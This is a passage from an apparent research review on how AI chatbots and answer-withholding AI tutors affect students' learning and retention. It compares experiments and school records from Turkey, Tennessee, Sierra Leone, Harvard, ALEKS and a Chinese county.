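Prediction 6 is that learners rate the easier condition as better for learning. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, people with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but averaged 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher marked their explanations. People who had to explain the chatbot's answers back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. This fits the prediction, although the differences in these marks could be due to chance. People also found the different versions about equally demanding, so it is unclear whether the standard chatbot was the easier condition.

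The Othello players made a similar mistake. After playing alone, those who had earlier used AI rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, while those who had never used it rated theirs at 2.51, though the two groups had played about equally well. This is more surprising than overconfidence straight after using a chatbot, because the players had just seen how they did without AI.

The Middlebury students don't fit the prediction. Right after studying, the AI group rated its knowledge at about 4.8 out of 10, no higher than the other group rated its own, but then scored higher on the test. The AI group had enjoyed the work more but didn't take that as a sign of having learned more.

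Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their score, or would have changed it. Students who had used only ordinary sources thought AI would have added 25 percentage points. Those in the AI group estimated a gain of 3.8 points, close to the actual gain of 5.1 points a week after studying. Trying AI on a task may correct some overly high expectations, although it didn't for the Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor.

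People can also expect too little from AI. Forecasters in a study by Lira and colleagues expected feedback from experienced human editors to help more than practice with AI, but people who practised with AI improved more. Some mistaken predictions may therefore reflect general opinions about AI more than any feeling of ease while studying.

Students often know the risks in general terms. When Contractor and Reyes asked them how AI affects learning, 54 per cent of those who gave a usable answer said it depends on how people use it, and 42 per cent mentioned shortcuts or cheating. Even so, about a third of the students who used ChatGPT in one study had it write their essays, although they had been told to learn the topic and would be tested on it.

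## Does it help if the learner tries before the AI explains?

Trying a problem before getting help from an AI model probably makes the help more useful, but there is little direct evidence. Prediction 3 is that trying first beats getting help first, mainly on understanding and transfer. When researchers randomly assigned people to try first or get help first, those who tried first did better on unaided tests. The tests were not delayed, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts. Most other work on AI and productive failure either measures how the model behaves or compares different kinds of help after an attempt.

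### Why would the order matter?

An explanation is more useful to someone who already has a question. After her failed check, Maya knew which step to study. If she had read the explanation first, each step might have seemed equally obvious.

*Struggle First, Prompt Later* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) reviews several explanations for why trying first helps, most of them from research on pretesting, in which learners answer questions about material before they study it. An attempt may bring related knowledge to mind, as Kapur and Roll also suggest, and a wrong guess may become a link in memory between the question and the right answer. Sana and Carpenter propose that a question makes people search for its answer and pay closer attention until they find it. If so, learners might pay less attention to the reasoning in a chatbot's reply when the answer comes first.

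Experiments with search engines also suggest that trying first helps. In 2021 Saskia Giebl, the Bjorks and colleagues asked some people to attempt a difficult problem before searching Google for the information they needed. These people later remembered more of what they had found than people who searched immediately. The benefit was greater for those who already knew something about the subject, as cognitive load theory would predict.

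### Experiments that randomised the order

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, had people practise high school mathematics problems and then answer new but similar questions without help. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,200 participants to try each practice problem either before or after seeing the correct answer, and to get either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation from a language model. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, some of these explanations were standard and others were tailored to the learner.

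People who got explanations did better on the test than people who saw only answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems first. This also supports prediction 2, since the researchers assigned the explanations at random. The result doesn't show whether people who saw only answers did worse than they would have without AI.

The effect of order is harder to isolate in this experiment, because nobody can make a real attempt at a problem after seeing its answer. People who saw the answer first missed some practice, which alone could have lowered their scores. But explanations also helped more when they followed an attempt. Practice alone should help about equally with or without an explanation, so this result is better evidence for Kapur's idea that trying prepares people to learn from what follows.

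In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these flawed explanations learned less than people who read correct ones but more than people who saw only correct answers.

The two groups in Akgun and Toker's study got more similar AI help. The students were taking a statistics course at an American university and had learned a test for comparing one set of counts with expected counts. In the next class, they had to find out whether password strength differed between a company's departments, which required a version of the test they hadn't learned. One randomly chosen group tried five questions about the problem on their own before getting access to ChatGPT. The other group could use ChatGPT from the start.

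Both groups worked through the problem with suggested prompts and had to explain each step in their own words, which made copying difficult. They then took an 11-question multiple-choice test on a new scenario.

| | Tried first | ChatGPT at once |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 29 | 31 |
| Test on the earlier lesson | 71.0 | 72.9 |
| Final test | 91.9 | 78.6 |

The gap on the final test is 1.54 SD, with a confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.1. This gap is more than four times the average advantage of 0.36 SD in Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis of productive failure, so the true effect is probably smaller.

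One possible reason for the gap is that Akgun and Toker dropped students who skipped the questions set before ChatGPT use, which only one group had to answer. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. They dropped 13 of 73 students in total, including those dropped for technical faults. Even if all 13 had been in the group that tried first, those students would have needed to average about 49 on the final test to close the gap.

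The students who tried first also had an extra activity, with questions on ideas they would need later, such as how to calculate expected counts. They may have benefited as much from knowing what to look for as from struggling. This would still be a reason to try first, but a teacher could get some of the same benefit by handing out the questions with the explanation.

A second study the following semester suggests that the true advantage is smaller. A new group made the same attempt before using ChatGPT and averaged 85.7 on the same final test. That was 7 points above the students who had used ChatGPT immediately the semester before, about half the original gap. The comparison is rough because these were different students, though they had scored about the same on the earlier lesson.

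That study mainly compared fixed questions with questions that an AI coach adapted to each student's replies, and found no significant difference. In a third study, on choosing between statistical models, students with the coach did better (76.9 against 69.7). Everyone in both studies tried first, so neither can show whether trying first helps.

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Akgun and Toker separated routine procedures from understanding. So the results support the claim in prediction 3 that trying first helps, but they do not test whether it helps mainly with understanding and transfer, as the prediction also holds.

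### Help after a mistake

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) did include a delayed test. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, practised maths for one class period on a program called NUMI. About a week later, 6,327 of them took a four-question test.

The program's AI tutor explained mostly after a wrong answer, when it named the likely misconception and led the pupil through the solution with questions. Before trying a problem, pupils could sometimes ask for a hint, which gave two possible first steps, one of them wrong.

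The trial doesn't test whether trying before getting help makes a difference, because the researchers randomised whether pupils had the AI tutor, not when they got help. Pupils without the tutor also tried each problem first, and they saw a worked solution if they got it wrong. The trial therefore compares two kinds of help, mostly given after a mistake. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) similarly considers explanations and Socratic questioning after errors. The Tennessee pupils also had an instructional video before they practised, so the lesson as a whole followed the usual order of direct instruction.

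Oreopoulos and colleagues also assigned about half the pupils to a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these pupils, 40.2 per cent of those with AI answered the delayed question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0 per cent of those without. The difference is about 0.07 SD and could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on a matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that any gain came from the practice. The gain would be small but not trivial for one class period, since practice without AI or the mastery rule added only about 4 percentage points on this exercise. Among pupils without the rule, the AI tutor had no clear benefit.

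The effect of the mastery rule alone is another example of how performance can be a poor guide to retention. Among pupils without AI, the rule raised the share who got three answers in a row right on the first exercise from about 30 to 58 per cent. Pupils under the rule also completed nearly five more questions on average. A week later, they did no better than pupils who had been free to move on.

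The AI tutor seemed to help pupils recover from mistakes. With the mastery rule, pupils using AI got the next attempt after a mistake right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent without AI, though they took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that hints before an attempt explain most of this advantage at first, but not all of it later. A small hint before an attempt may therefore be useful, provided the pupil still has something to work out.

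### Building productive failure into a chatbot

A chatbot that follows Kapur's design has to hold back its explanation while keeping the learner working. Puech, Macina and colleagues, including Kapur, developed a method called StratL to make OpenAI's GPT-4o do this (*Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, 2024).

After each message from a student, a language model labels things such as a calculation error, a request for the solution or a sign of frustration. StratL then uses these labels and the tutor's previous aim to choose the tutor's next aim, following rules written with learning scientists, and adds instructions for that aim to GPT-4o's prompt. For example, the tutor might give a hint to a student who is stuck, or ask one who is making progress to turn a rough idea into a formula.

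Puech and colleagues first tested this with GPT-4 playing the students, to see whether the tutor followed the plan. Among other things, they measured how many important steps students found without the tutor revealing them. A simpler tutor that only asked for the next step did about as well as StratL, because it never revealed any. But it got students to give an average of only 1.3 different solutions per problem, compared with 2.3 for StratL. A tutor can therefore score well for withholding help without getting students to explore different solutions.

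They then tested StratL with 17 ninth-grade pupils in Singapore, who each spent 15 minutes with either StratL or the same model with ordinary tutoring instructions. About half the pupils worked on the footballer problem from Kapur's lessons. On that problem, pupils with StratL produced 2.6 solutions on average, while those with the ordinary tutor produced no more than one. Pupils rated StratL less helpful than the ordinary tutor (1.2 out of 3 compared with 2.0), though with so few pupils this difference could easily be due to chance. One pupil complained that the AI kept asking them to check an answer that was already correct.

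This is evidence about how the tutor behaved and what pupils did during the attempt, but not about learning, because the session ended with a questionnaire instead of a lesson and a test. Pupils also failed less often than in Kapur's lessons; 62 per cent solved their problem.

In *Exploring the Use of Generative AI to Realize Productive Failure*, Kondo, Tohyama and colleagues (2024) had students use AI during the attempt itself. The 35 language students, in Japan, had little programming experience. They worked in pairs to design small programs and had a chatbot write the code. They then studied the programming language and used what they had learned to modify their work. Kondo and colleagues reasoned that beginners mostly fail because of misspelt commands and similar slips, which teach them little about solving the problem. With a chatbot handling those, students could try out their ideas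 and see which ones didn't work.

The chat records show that this didn't always happen. One student kept adding features to a version of Tetris, including falling bombs, and noticed when they failed to appear. Another mostly told the chatbot that the code didn't work and asked it to try again. In a survey at the end of the course, students recalled having been more reluctant about programming before it than after. But the study had no comparison group and no programming test, so it can't show whether the students learned more this way. They may also have missed useful practice by letting the chatbot write the code.

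### Trials that could add evidence

Davis and Kumar (2026), in *Investigating the Retrieval Effect with and without AI Support*, registered a trial with 141 economics students at Virginia Tech. On 1 May 2026, one group was to answer practice questions from memory, another to answer them with Microsoft's Copilot available, and a third to read about something unrelated. After a five-minute lecture on another topic, all the students were to take a graded exercise without AI. The registry entry, last updated that month, contains no results.

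The trial tests access to AI during retrieval practice, not whether students try before getting help. Students with Copilot can ask it immediately, and those who do may not recall much themselves. A five-minute gap is also too short to measure retention, although the researchers planned to look at later midterm questions on the same topic. The trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.39 SD or more, which is twice the loss that Bastani and colleagues found with GPT Base. Finding no significant difference would therefore not mean that Copilot was harmless.

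Timing can also mean when in a course students get access to AI. In their study of AI help with proofs, Chen and colleagues gave 75 students access earlier than another 78. The students with early access had higher average homework scores, but on the next midterm, taken without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, not a significant difference. The study compares having AI with not having it for part of a course, so it doesn't show whether students should try each problem before asking AI for help.

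In a survey reported in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 90 per cent of students said the timing of their AI use makes at least some difference to their learning. However, their classes had taught them to reason first and consult AI afterwards, so they may have been repeating that advice.

*Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) proposes a more direct experiment. One group would get an AI's suggestions at the start, another would get the same suggestions after exploring the problem alone, and a third would get none. Everyone would then work unaided on a new task. The main outcome would be how many different approaches people try. To settle prediction 3, the experiment would also need a delayed test of understanding and equal total time for the two groups with AI.

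## Do AI tutors that withhold the answer protect learning?

AI tutors that withhold answers probably prevent the learning losses that answer-giving assistants can cause. It is less clear that they teach people more than practising without AI, and there is very little evidence that they improve retention. To show that withholding answers prevents harm, researchers have to compare these tutors with assistants that give answers. To show that the tutors work better than ordinary practice, they need a group without AI, and to show that the tutors improve retention, they need a delayed test.

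### Does withholding answers prevent harm?

The best evidence still comes from the Turkish classrooms, where students who got hints from GPT Tutor avoided the exam loss that GPT Base caused. But Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that withholding the answer can discourage weaker learners, and that people may find ways around it. They tried instead leaving the answer available and coaching people on how they used it.

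In August 2026 the team at LMU Munich had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones unaided. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. One group had no AI, and the rest had an assistant that offered guidance at first and gave the full answer only if asked.

Some people with the assistant also got written feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time. Others earned points, which had no cash value. A correct answer earned ten points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, but one if they had asked for the full answer.

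| | Practice problems where people asked for the answer | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

People with only the assistant did about as well as people without AI. But the figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of 5, so the assistant could still have done harm. That range includes a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, which was 0.20 SD, or about 7 points here. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for an answer discouraged people from taking it. Fewer than 40 per cent of those with only the assistant ever asked for one, while 61 per cent of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had used the AI mainly for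 answers.

Feedback reduced requests for answers and raised scores on the final problems by five or six points, averaged over the groups with and without points. The improvement in scores is tentative because, although it was significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = 0.03), the 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. Even with feedback, people scored only about as well as the group without AI.

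About as many people asked for at least one answer with the feedback as without it. But after taking one answer, people who got feedback took the next one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent without feedback. The points scheme made people use the assistant less overall but didn't improve their scores, perhaps because it also put them off useful guidance.

### Are questions better than explanations?

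In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Michael Asher, Meng Cao and Paulo Carvalho of Carnegie Mellon University tested a tutor that steps in after every mistake. They recruited 400 American adults online, all of whom had just failed to write an equation for a fenced field beside a river. Each person then practised on three related problems, such as writing the equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate (2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500).

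After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation and a diagram. A third group got the explanation and diagram too, and after a mistake, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two or three sentences about their own error. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which had instructions to lead them to the equation through questions. It gave the answer only if they hadn't found it after six replies.

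One person in this group started with *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, then asked how the gate would change it. The person removed a whole side. When the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, the person found the right equation.

Everyone took a test straight afterwards. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one was another problem about a fence with a missing side, and one combined several features.

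| Feedback | Minutes of practice | Harder versions | Missing side | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
| General explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| General and personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Socratic questions | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

On the harder versions, people who got Socratic questions scored 9 points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two explanation groups. Asher and colleagues had predicted in their registered plan that Socratic questioning would not help, so they are unlikely to have biased the analysis towards finding a benefit. But the advantage was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it did not appear on the other two questions.

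Personalised explanations did no better than general ones, although people rated them slightly more helpful. Explanations also did not clearly beat the bare answer, so this result does not support prediction 2. The two explanation groups averaged about 4 points more than people who saw only the equation, but the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 13 points higher. Kumar and colleagues did find a benefit from explanations given after an attempt. Asher and colleagues suggest that beginners may learn as much by comparing their own answer with the correct one as by reading why the correct one is right.

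The Socratic group's advantage is harder to interpret because its practice took almost twice as long. People who got explanations needed about 2.4 minutes per problem, so they could have done two or three more in the extra six minutes. If those problems had raised their scores by 9 points, the Socratic tutor would have had no advantage.

The earlier assistance formula measures learning per minute. Nobody tested people on the harder versions before practice, but they had averaged 15 per cent on the opening question about the river. If they would have scored about the same on the harder versions, the Socratic group gained 39 points in 13.3 minutes, or 2.9 a minute, and the explanation groups gained 30 points in about 7 minutes, or 4.3 a minute. The Socratic group would have gained more per minute only if the starting level was above about 35 per cent.

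Still, explanations might not have led to more learning in the same amount of time, because people usually gain less from each extra problem as they practise. Asher and colleagues expect the Socratic tutor to remain better for learners with many knowledge gaps, but they haven't tested this.

The Socratic tutor could plausibly help such learners because its questions put the problems within their reach without doing the work for them. People in the Socratic group solved 31 per cent of the practice problems on their first try, and the tutor's questions raised the share they eventually solved to 75 per cent. People who corrected more of their mistakes also scored higher on the test, but they may have been more able to begin with. The tutor also differed from the written explanations in its encouraging tone and in giving people another try, so we can't tell from the experiment which feature mattered.

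People with the Socratic tutor found practice less frustrating and less draining than those who got explanations, even though it took longer. They also felt better prepared, and they were better prepared for the harder versions. By their own account the longer session was the easier one, so the result mainly shows that practice needn't be unpleasant when people have to produce an answer. It would count against prediction 6 if the longer session were actually the harder one.

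### Two years of Khanmigo

In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the tutor started a conversation after every attempt. In a school trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, most pupils had to start the conversation themselves and seldom did. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the trial, which ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Philip Oreopoulos also led the NUMI trial in the same county. The Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the poverty research centre J-PAL funded both trials.

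The pupils were below grade level in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo available to give hints and ask questions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included some practice software without conversational AI.

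Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year, and 0.08 SD more in the second year, when they practised for longer. Both estimates are close to the limit of what the trial could detect. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organisation didn't design or run the trial. He emphasises a figure of 0.14 SD, which is the second-year gain scaled up to allow for pupils who had left the remedial sessions. All three estimates are for the whole programme, of which Khanmigo was only a part.

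The AI may have contributed very little. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, while an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms. That comparison isn't randomised, but pupils' usage records also suggest the AI contributed little. In the second year, 96 per cent of the 563 pupils with matched records messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it after only 17 per cent of their mistakes in exercises.

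About 39 per cent of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, since the tutor's questions invited them. But one pupil asked for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong.

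Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle was getting pupils to use the tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils messaged the tutor no more often than before. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when pupils are given access to a tutor that withholds answers than of what they learn from working through mistakes with one.

### Trials with larger gains

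Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers made sure that pupils used the AI. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that favours questions over answers, in about half of their lessons. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Google tested its own product, with support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Oxford MeasurEd, an outside organisation, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

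The Guided Learning classes finished 0.26 SD ahead, with a wide confidence interval (0.03 to 0.49). Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. That conversion implies that pupils there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year on such tests, so a moderate effect looks very large when expressed in years.

Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 per cent. But the trial can't show that this approach caused the gain, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. Other parts of the Guided Learning lessons could also have contributed, since teachers introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

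Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started one SD above average, but only 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. Guiding questions do little for pupils who can't answer them. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading and digital skills also held some pupils back.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT with instructions to guide students and check their understanding. The company ran the trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some students used one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. The others used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI summaries switched off.

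Students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics in relative terms (for example, 69 marks instead of 60). In neuroscience there was no clear difference, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time. OpenAI published these as early results and did not report confidence intervals or the time between study and exam, so they are hard to compare with the other trials. The company has since started working on ways to measure learning over longer periods.

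In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with classes in which experienced instructors had students work on problems and discuss them. The 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic with the tutor and another in class, in random order. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

The researchers built the tutor for these two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, so its success may not carry over to a general chatbot with a short instruction to withhold answers. They also tested students immediately after the lessons. They declared no competing interests in the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024). According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), they recommend using the tutor to introduce new material before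 class, which would leave class time for harder problems and group work.

The gains in Sierra Leone and at Harvard are far larger than those from Khanmigo, but both the tutors and the comparisons differed. The comparison group for Khanmigo had lessons that often included similar software. In Sierra Leone and at Harvard, researchers compared two whole ways of teaching, and withholding answers was only one of many differences between them.

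### Does the learning last?

In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested students again a week after practice. They had noticed that students often ask a chatbot vague questions and get more help than they need. The HelpCoach tool checks whether the student has said both what knowledge they are missing and what kind of help they want, such as a hint or an example. If not, it suggests how to rewrite the question. The student can still ask for the answer.

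The 40 students in the experiment were learning Vue.js, a tool for building web pages. All had a chatbot and some training in how to ask for help, and half also had HelpCoach. They took the same six-question test before practice, immediately after it and a week later.

| | With HelpCoach | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|
| Score before practice | 3.0 out of 6 | 3.5 out of 6 |
| Gain straight after practice | 1.9 | 1.2 |
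| Gain after a week | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The difference between the groups right after practice could easily be due to chance. A week later it was 1.10 SD, and students with HelpCoach had kept their gains while the others had lost most of theirs. Prediction 4 implies this pattern if using a chatbot without coaching is the easier kind of practice.

The result needs repeating with more students. Only 30 of the 40 students came back, 17 with HelpCoach and 13 without, so the gap may have widened partly because of who returned. The true difference could be from about 0.3 to 1.9 SD. The HelpCoach group also started lower and had more room to improve. Since everyone had a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether coached students remembered more than they would have without AI.

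The NUMI trial did include pupils without AI, and both groups had a single class period. Pupils with the AI tutor completed about one question fewer on the first exercise, so extra practice can't explain their small, uncertain advantage after a week. In this way, the result is more informative than the Socratic tutor's larger gain.

The longer trials provide little evidence about what pupils retained. In the Sierra Leone trial, researchers finished collecting data on 10 December 2025, five days after the last lessons, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Pupils had met some of the material weeks before, but nobody tested them again later. The Khanmigo trial followed some pupils who had the programme only in its first year. A year later, they were 0.06 SD ahead of pupils who had never had it, but the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.18.

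The table shows which comparisons each trial made. An answer-giving comparison means any chatbot that supplied the answer on request.

| | Answer-giving AI | No AI | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maier and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Turning Errors into Successes* | No | Yes | No |
| Kestin and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Not reported |
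| Google and Fab AI | No | Yes | End of programme |
| Oreopoulos and Low | No | Yes | End of each term |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | No | Yes | After a week |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | No | After a week |

None of these trials compared all three kinds of practice and then tested people after a delay. The Turkish trial came closest, but nobody knows whether pupils who practised with GPT Tutor would still have done as well a month later as those who practised with books and notes.

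## Does the pattern appear in ordinary schoolwork?

The pattern appears in two large sets of records on students who chose their own tools. After chatbots became available, students finished their work faster but did worse on supervised tests. Both studies cover far more students and a much longer period than the experiments, but neither assigned AI at random. One team could not tell who used AI, and the other relied on pupils' memories of when they started.

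### Word problems and graph problems

More than four million students use ALEKS, McGraw Hill's mathematics program, each year. A student can paste its word problems into a chatbot and answer them within seconds, but questions that require reading a graph or drawing one on the screen are harder to give to a chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to look for signs of AI use in 3.2 million practice records from 2015 to 2025.

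If students had simply become quicker or more careless, they should have spent less time on both kinds of problem. If they were pasting questions into chatbots, the time should have fallen mainly on word problems, and only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers therefore measured how the gap between the two kinds of problem changed:

average log time = topic's usual level + level for that quarter + β × (1 for word problems, 0 for graph problems) × quarters since ChatGPT

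The first two terms account for some topics taking longer than others and for changes that affect every topic at once. Using logarithms makes β roughly the proportional change per quarter. For college students β was −0.0284, so time on word problems fell by about 2.8 per cent a quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, this relative time fell by 26.9 per cent (e^(−0.0284 × 11) is about 0.73).

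| Level of course | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Time on graph problems stayed steady. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, so the later fall in time on word problems doesn't continue an older trend. The age pattern is also plausible, since ten-year-olds do less of their schoolwork unsupervised. These averages include students who never used AI, so those who did presumably saved more time than the table shows.

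Rismanchian and colleagues also studied a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Some students take it at home, unsupervised, and others take it under supervision. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6 per cent faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students didn't change (confidence interval −3 to +3 per cent). This is good evidence that the extra speed came from outside help, but the data cover time spent answering test questions. The researchers had no supervised study sessions to compare with the study times in the table.

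Students can take the placement test, practise on ALEKS, and then retake the test. The researchers used the retake to measure retention, although its scores also reflect what students had learned elsewhere. ALEKS normally chooses questions based on a student's earlier answers, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers analysed only the one question in thirty that it assigned at random.

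Among supervised students, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a fall from 67 to 60 per cent correct would lower them by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent on word problems and did not decline on graph problems. By a standard conversion, the 25 per cent fall in odds is equivalent to a loss of about 0.16 SD, close to the 0.19 SD in the Turkish classrooms.

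This retention result rests on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions. The confidence interval runs from a 2 to a 44 per cent fall in the odds. When the researchers assumed a single drop after ChatGPT instead of a steady decline, the estimated fall shrank to 18 per cent, which could be due to chance.

Unsupervised students' results make the AI explanation more convincing. On the randomly assigned questions, their odds of answering word problems correctly rose by 85 per cent relative to graph problems. Weaker reading skills since the pandemic might explain why supervised students did worse on word problems, but weaker reading wouldn't make unsupervised students faster and more accurate.

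The study times and the retention answers come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got the questions wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) follows individual pupils from homework to exams, using up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked these pupils when they had first used generative AI. About 80 per cent had used it by then, mostly through general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Pupils in the Khanmigo trial, by contrast, seldom used the tutor their schools provided.

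The researchers compared changes in scores using a method called difference-in-differences. For a pupil who started using AI in September 2024, they measured how the pupil's exam results had changed since August, then subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who never used AI. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups. It assumes that their scores would have moved in parallel without AI, as they had before the first group started using it.

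The table shows estimated effects six to ten months after pupils first used AI, except in the last two rows, which cover pupils who had started using it at least two years earlier. Percentages are relative to the average score of pupils who did not use AI.

| | Change | In SD |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | +1.9 |
| Monthly exams, all subjects | −20% | −1.4 |
| Monthly exams, mathematics | −22% | −0.84 |
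| High school entrance exam | −24% | −1.5 |
| College entrance exam | −18% | −1.3 |

Average time on a homework assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. The loss on monthly exams built up over about six months and then levelled off. Teachers write the monthly exams and might have made them easier as pupils fell behind, but the loss was similar (23 per cent) on exams that were the same across the county.

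The entrance exams cover several years' work, so a pupil who had only recently started using AI had learned most of the material without it. Across all AI users, the loss on each entrance exam was about 7 per cent. The much larger losses in the table apply only to the earliest users.

Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 per cent on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost about 30 per cent. Losses were largest in social science subjects such as politics and geography (27 per cent) and smallest in Chinese (9 per cent). Most experiments with AI have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where pupils lose most.

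### Are the Chinese losses too large?

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the 1.4 SD loss extraordinarily large for education research. A leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 SD, less than a quarter as large.

The overall loss looks large partly because a pupil's average across seven to nine subjects varies less than a score in one subject, so the same loss in marks is larger in standard deviations. The mathematics figure of 0.84 SD is easier to compare with other studies. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20 per cent loss is close to the 17 per cent in the Turkish trial, but percentages depend on how high the average score is. In standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics is more than four times the Turkish one. Months of use could do more damage than four lessons, but the Turkish trial doesn't confirm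 the size of the Chinese effect.

Something else may also have lowered pupils' scores at about the time they started using AI. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to find work elsewhere, and who might then both turn to AI and do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large falls are extremely rare among pupils not using AI. They found only five whose exam average dropped by more than 20 per cent over six months. Demombynes accepts that shocks like this can't explain the whole result, though they may have inflated it somewhat.

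That reply raises another doubt about the data, because illness, family trouble and lost interest in school should have caused more than five falls of that size among so many teenagers. The family records also look doubtful, since they show about half the families earning less than 500 yuan a month (roughly US$70) in a county where economic output per person is nearly US$6,000 a year. Neither point shows that the exam scores are wrong, but both are reasons to check the records before relying on the exact estimates.

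The self-reported dates of first use are a more serious problem. Teachers told pupils to look up when they had registered for their AI tools, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if pupils had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before those dates, which didn't happen. If the reported dates were too early, the losses would appear to build up more slowly than they really did.

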